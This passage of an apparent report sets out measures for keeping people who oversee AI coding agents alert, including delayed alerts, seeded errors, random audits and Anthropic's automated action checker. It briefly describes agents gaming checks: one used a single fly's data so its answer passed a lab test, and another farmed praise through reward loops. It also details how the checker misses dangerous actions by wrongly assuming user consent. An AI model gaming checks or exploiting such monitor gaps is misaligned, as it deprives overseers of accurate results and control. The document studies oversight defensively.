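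The claim that penalties discourage open correction is still a prediction. Lightman, Yang, Xie and their colleagues used reward models to choose among solutions or next steps. They did not train a model with the penalties and check whether it became less open about its mistakes.

There are also reasons to penalise an error even if the agent corrects it. The agent has wasted time and may have done damage before the repair. If it were rewarded for every correct step, including repairs, it could gain by making mistakes in order to fix them. MacGlashan and colleagues note that treating human feedback as a reward to maximise has often produced such loops, in which an agent collects praise through unintended behaviour.

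A penalty that reflected the actual harm would avoid both problems. In the shipping example, an agent might lose one point for a wrong edit it reverted and ten for one it left in place. It would then score highest by avoiding the mistake and second highest by repairing it. Labelers would need to mark both the wrong edit and the step that reverted it, and the people running the training would set the penalty.

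## Measures meant to keep reviewers flagging

A reviewer who misses an error needs different help from one who sees it and waits, or one who sees it and doesn't make the effort to report it. Automated checkers are the only measure that has had large tests on the work of AI agents. Most of the evidence for other measures comes from hospitals, airports and laboratory experiments.

| Measure | Reason for silence it mainly addresses | Evidence |
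|---|---|---|
| Delayed alerts | Waiting out of habit | Borrowed from hospital alarm records |
| Flags that do not stop the agent | Indifference, or reasonable waiting that leaves no record | Borrowed from choice experiments |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Missing the error | Borrowed from visual search and airport screening, plus one small experiment on AI-written code |
| Random audits | None directly, but they show how much people miss | Sampling theory and proposals |
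| Automated checkers | Missing the error, and approving out of habit | Tested on AI agents, by the developer |
| Rewards, rotation and better displays | Indifference and inattention | Mostly proposals, with some borrowed evidence |

### Delaying alerts until brief problems pass

If software alerts a person to every suspected error, many alerts will be about errors that the agent fixes moments later. If the software waits briefly before sending each alert, it can drop some of these, so the person has fewer chances to learn that alerts need no response.

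*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) reprints a 2009 study that estimated the effect of such a delay in a Utah intensive care unit. Over 200 hours, an observer recorded 1,214 alarms, of which 934 led to no action. Half of all alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. A 14-second delay would have removed 51.3% of the 934, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67.1%. If software had also recognised routine care, such as clearing a patient's airway, 274 would have remained.

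Görges and his co-authors calculated these figures from the recorded durations and did not delay any alarms. A delay would also have postponed or hidden some of the 280 alarms that staff did act on. The benefit depends on the type of alarm. Staff acted on 11% of alarms about the volume of a patient's breaths, but on 83% of infusion pump alarms. The pump alarms never stopped without someone's help, so delaying them would only have made staff respond later.

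Other hospital records also suggest that longer delays would greatly reduce the number of alarms. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* predicts 44% fewer low-oxygen alarms at one common setting if the delay rises from 20 to 40 seconds. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* treats its similar estimates as maximums, because the records cannot show which problems would have become worse. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009), a commentary on the Utah study, suggests that a delay might be safe if alarms for crucial events, such as a stopped heart, still sounded immediately. An AI agent about to delete a database should likewise trigger an immediate alert.

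The software should still log every error it hides. Otherwise nobody could see that the agent keeps opening the wrong file, or check whether the delay had concealed something important. Hospitals have often neglected such logging. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that their hospital's monitoring system kept alarm logs for only 90 days, so they regularly copied the logs onto a USB stick. They wrote rules for labelling past alarms by whether staff had changed the patient's breathing support or medication soon afterwards. A log of an agent's errors could similarly record which ones the agent corrected, which would give a self-correction rate for each type of error.

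#### Setting the delay by prediction

Some patient monitors already adjust the delay to the problem. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a setting that takes into account how far and for how long a reading has been beyond its limit. For an agent, the delay could depend on the predicted chance p that an error will persist. Suppose an alert costs the overseer c minutes of attention and a delay adds g minutes to the repair if the error persists. Alerting at once costs c, while waiting costs p(c + g) on average, so waiting is better when

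g < c(1 − p)/p.

If an alert takes two minutes, the software can wait as long as the delay would add less than eight minutes to the repair when p is 20%, two minutes when p is 50%, or 13 seconds when p is 90%. For an action that can't be undone, g is so large that the software should not wait.

The prediction should also change the longer an error goes uncorrected. In Duan and colleagues' desktop runs, 45% of errors persisted and about half of the corrections came within two steps, so an error that is still there after two steps has about a 62% chance of persisting. If software could detect every error and correction, waiting two steps before alerting reviewers would remove about 27 of every 100 alerts.

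A prediction that an error will correct itself should postpone an alert but never cancel it, since ReCoF failed to identify a quarter to two fifths of persisting errors. Delaying alerts also does little for a developer who watches the agent live and sees the errors anyway. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody knows whether reducing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

### Flags that do not stop the agent

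Reviewers have less reason to stay silent if flagging is quick and does not interrupt the work. A coding tool could let a developer press one key to mark a step as wrong while the agent continues. The tool would save the surrounding steps and later record whether the agent corrected the error.

If a flag takes five seconds instead of two minutes, it is worth the effort for much smaller errors. When an error would take three minutes to fix, a two-minute flag is worthwhile only if such errors correct themselves less than a third of the time. With a five-second flag, that limit rises to 97%.

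That calculation assumes somebody acts on the flag. If flags go into a file that the team reads once a month, they help find recurring faults but don't prevent the immediate loss. The software could solve this by checking again after a few steps and returning the flag to the developer if the error is still there. The developer then wouldn't have to remember to look again, a requirement that made waiting risky in the earlier calculations.

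The evidence for this measure is indirect. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, making checking much cheaper raised the checking rate only modestly. Developers may also need to see results from their flags, such as a fix to a confusing file name or a message that their flag caught an error the agent hadn't corrected. Telling them only how often the agent corrected itself could teach them to stop flagging.

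Software can log some self-corrected errors automatically. For example, it can detect that a file has returned to its earlier state, even if the agent never mentioned a mistake. It will have more trouble detecting when an agent acts on a false belief and later drops it, so automatic logs can supplement human flags but not replace them.

### Seeded errors with feedback

To keep baggage screeners alert, airports use threat image projection, a system that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a screener who spots the item learns immediately that it was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that screeners would otherwise get little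 feedback, because they rarely encounter real threats.

In ordinary checking work, people are also more likely to learn of their wrong rejections than of their wrong acceptances. *You shall not pass* points out that people who check identity cards find out when they have rejected a genuine one, because its owner can produce other proof. They may never find out about a fake they accepted, just as a developer may never learn that an error they let pass has persisted.

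Becker and colleagues tested seeding with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In an experiment with 81 students, adding 50 seeded trials to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of targets they found in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

The improvement depended on how often the target appeared among the seeds. The detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the seeds. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, students did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared among the seeds. Reviewers who receive only seeded wrong-file edits may therefore not get better at noticing invented figures.

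Eye tracking helps explain this. Seeds led students to look first at items resembling the more common seeded letter. The share of targets missed because students never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but students were no less likely to look straight at a target and fail to recognise it. Seeding therefore seems to direct people's attention. It may not change how a developer behaves when they see an error and expect the agent to fix it, unless the feedback shows that the error remained.

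Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied trust in automation more directly. In a process-control simulation, people who had experienced rare failures of an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The closest test for AI-written code is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may explain part of the gain.

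#### Estimating what reviewers miss

Seeds also allow a team to estimate how many real errors reviewers overlook. Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 seeded errors, or 65%, and flag 130 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the work contains about

130 / 0.65 = 200

real errors, of which 70 have no flag.

This estimate assumes that the seeds are as easy to find as the real errors and cover the same types. It also assumes that reviewers don't recognise the seeds or tell one another where they are, and that all 130 flags are correct. If reviewers caught only half of the real errors, there would be 260 of them. Even if every assumption holds, 40 seeds are too few for a precise answer, and the plausible range is roughly 170 to 260.

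A team also needs to test reviewers on sound work, since someone who flags everything will catch every seeded error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 sound items measures the sensitivity d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Two such tests could easily miss a drop from 2.12 to 1.53, the fall calculated earlier for a reviewer who starts looking at only five steps in eight. With 400 sound items, the standard error falls to 0.16. Their method measures sensitivity only to the types of error the team has seeded.

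#### How seeds change what reviewers experience

Seeded errors that the agent does not correct also counteract the lesson that errors fix themselves. If an agent corrects 80 of 100 errors and the team adds 20 that persist, the self-correction rate reviewers see falls from 80% to 67% (80 of 120).

Seeding errors can make the agent seem to correct itself less often than it does, which can lead reviewers to flag too much. If a flag takes two minutes and an uncorrected error wastes eight, staying silent is better on average when the agent corrects 80% of its errors, but flagging looks better to a reviewer who thinks the rate is 67%. This false impression may still be useful, because people who learn from experience tend to neglect rare losses. A team can reduce excess flagging by telling reviewers the true rates and seeding mainly serious errors, which are worth flagging at either rate.

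Seeding errors takes up a lot of reviewers' time at the rates used in the laboratory, where a quarter of all trials in the 81-student experiment were seeds. A seed left in working code by mistake can also do damage, and in a live run the agent might repair the seed or build on it. Placing seeds in copies of recorded runs keeps them away from both working code and the live agent, though reviewers may behave differently if they know they are looking at a copy.

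Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may concentrate on spotting planted errors.

### Random audits of unflagged work

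In an audit, a second person examines a random sample of the work that nobody flagged. This can find real errors that reviewers let through, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people reviewed an output, what defects it had, and whether somebody found them during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use.

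If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged items and finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all unflagged items contain an error. This is because, if a share p of them contained errors, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives approximately the same limit.

Up to about 100 errors could still remain among 10,000 unflagged items. Rare errors are especially hard to find this way. If one item in a thousand contains an error, an audit of 300 items has only a 26% chance of including at least one.

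The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only 65% of errors, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Giving auditors some seeded errors would show how much to adjust the limit.

Auditors also need to look at how the agent reached its result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case from a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. An agent had to calculate how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off, but it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

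Reading those steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, so an audit of 300 such runs would take 150 hours.

At the largest AI companies, reviewers would learn little about rare problems from such audits. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of internal agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so between 50 and 100 million records a week have no flag. Even if an audit of 300 unflagged records found no problems, half a million or more of the unflagged records could still have them. A small random sample would still add something, because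 reviewing only flagged records cannot reveal what the monitors miss.

An audit can lead reviewers to flag more only if the team tells them what it found. They then learn about errors that they did not flag and that persisted, which they seldom see in ordinary work. The auditor can also ask whether they noticed those errors at the time, although they may not remember accurately weeks later.

### Fewer, weightier checks

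People may judge more carefully if they have fewer decisions to make and each one matters more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, they can monitor the agent or review its work in batches. Users of Claude Code reject a far larger share of the agent's plans than of its individual actions, which suggests they can be selective when a decision seems to matter.

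The same document suggests relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is sensible only if a team judges each type of action separately.

#### Passing routine checks to software

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with an automated checker. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. For most other actions, a language model runs a quick check that errs towards blocking. If the action looks risky, the model checks it again more carefully. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot affect the result. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

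In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers blocked only six that the checker allowed. Unlike the testers' success rate, the checker's did not change with session length.

The checker did less well on real mistakes by agents. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the checker had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, and the checker may miss a larger share of the dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

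In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. People make the same mistake when they extend their trust from one action to another.

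Anthropic's checker had to balance missed dangers against unnecessary interruptions. The quick first decision alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second decision reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but increased misses. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, this version would block about 48, eight of them justifiably. A person could examine those 48 far more carefully than all 10,000.

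Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions.

The difference may not be due to the checker, because Anthropic did not assign sessions at random. People who chose auto mode may have used it for less risky work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. Anthropic also developed the checker and ran the tests itself. It still recommends that people personally review risky changes to live systems.

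#### Deferring to the checker

A checker can also lead people to stop flagging errors. After watching it stop dozens of bad commands, they may assume that it will stop the next one, and they may lose practice at finding errors themselves.

Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With the strongest, it caught 99.3% while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed. The organisation had let practice lapse because the strong checker made practice less valuable. Better checking still lowered its expected costs overall.

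These results come from a model, but a similar decline may have occurred in medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance for other procedures, and in 22.4% afterward. Differences in patients or effort between the two periods could also explain the fall.

A team can plan for reviewers to flag more doubtful cases while the checker is down. In the simulation with the strongest checker, allowing people to flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raised the share of errors they caught from 21.5% to 50.6%. Regular practice would help more, but only if reviewers do it. Nuclear regulators in the United States therefore require licensed reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours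 under supervision before returning to normal duty.

### Rewards, rotation and better displays

Reviewers who notice an error but don't care about it need a reason to report it. Roth and colleagues found that a small bonus for checking was far more effective than making checking easier. Mitchell and colleagues propose rewarding careful oversight and removing output targets that discourage it. They also advise against assigning review to anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved.

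A bonus for each flag would encourage people to flag everything, so the payment needs a penalty for flagging sound work. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 seeded errors and 400 steps that the team has verified as sound. At $5 for each seeded error caught, flagging everything earns $200. A $1 penalty for each wrong flag turns that into a $200 loss, so the reviewer does better by judging each step. A flag on a real error that the agent later corrected must count as correct, or people will learn to stay silent about such errors.

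To reduce tiredness, Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting long sessions, sharing high-stakes work among several people, and moving reviewers between tasks with and without AI. To counter habit, they propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption an approval rests on. The proposals draw on research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them with people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Reviewers could also start answering a compulsory question without thinking about it.

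Better displays can help people notice errors, which they need to do before a pause button is of much use. Passi and Singh argue that a display should highlight the few signs that let a person recognise a failure while there is still time to act.

One researcher in the biology laboratory used a simple graph of the positions of flies' left and right front legs to check an analysis of how flies walk. These legs should move in opposite directions, so if they did not, something had gone wrong early on. But two of the laboratory's programming languages start counting from different numbers, so an agent could attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph.

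The graph came from the fly data, whereas the green ticks in the display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relied on the agent's assessment of its own work. That difference may be important, but Passi and Singh studied how one laboratory worked and did not measure whether such graphs help people catch more errors. They also argue that companies must give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find.

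### A sample protocol

The following plan is for a team of five people who review a coding agent's work. Nobody has tested this combination of measures, so the team could first try it with two or three randomly chosen reviewers and compare them with the others. The numbers in the plan are starting points.

1. **Separate out actions that nobody can undo.** A named person approves each deletion of data, payment or change to a live system. Before reading the agent's explanation, they write down what they expect the action to change.
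2. **Give routine approvals to an automated checker.** People review the agent's plan before it starts and its finished changes as a batch.
3. **Log every detected error and delay some alerts.** The software records whether the agent corrected each error. It waits two steps before alerting anyone to an error that is easy to undo, and less if the error looks likely to persist. Alerts about irreversible actions appear immediately.
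4. **Let reviewers flag with one key.** The agent continues working. If the error is still there five steps later, the software returns the flag to the reviewer and asks what to do.
5. **Test reviewers every month.** Each receives 20 seeded errors and 80 verified sound steps in copies of recorded runs, with the results the same day. Across five people, this gives the 100 errors and 400 sound steps in Gan and Gan's more precise test. The seeds include false beliefs and invented figures as well as wrong-file edits.
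6. **Audit 60 random unflagged items every month.** A second person reads how the agent reached each result. If they find no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 5%. After five such months it is about 1%, provided that the agent and the work have not changed much.
7. **Practise without the checker.** Each reviewer spends half a day a month finding errors unaided, and the team compares the results with those from normal work.
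8. **Find out why before responding to a fall in flagging.** The team pauses a few recorded runs just after an error and asks reviewers what they have seen. Those who missed the error may need breaks or a better display. Those who expected the agent to fix it should see examples of similar errors that stayed. Those who noticed it but had no reason to report it need time and credit for doing so.

The audits would take the most time, 30 hours a month at half an hour per item, compared with about eight hours for the seeded tests if each step takes a minute. A team without that much time could audit fewer items and accept a less certain answer, but it should still choose the items at random.
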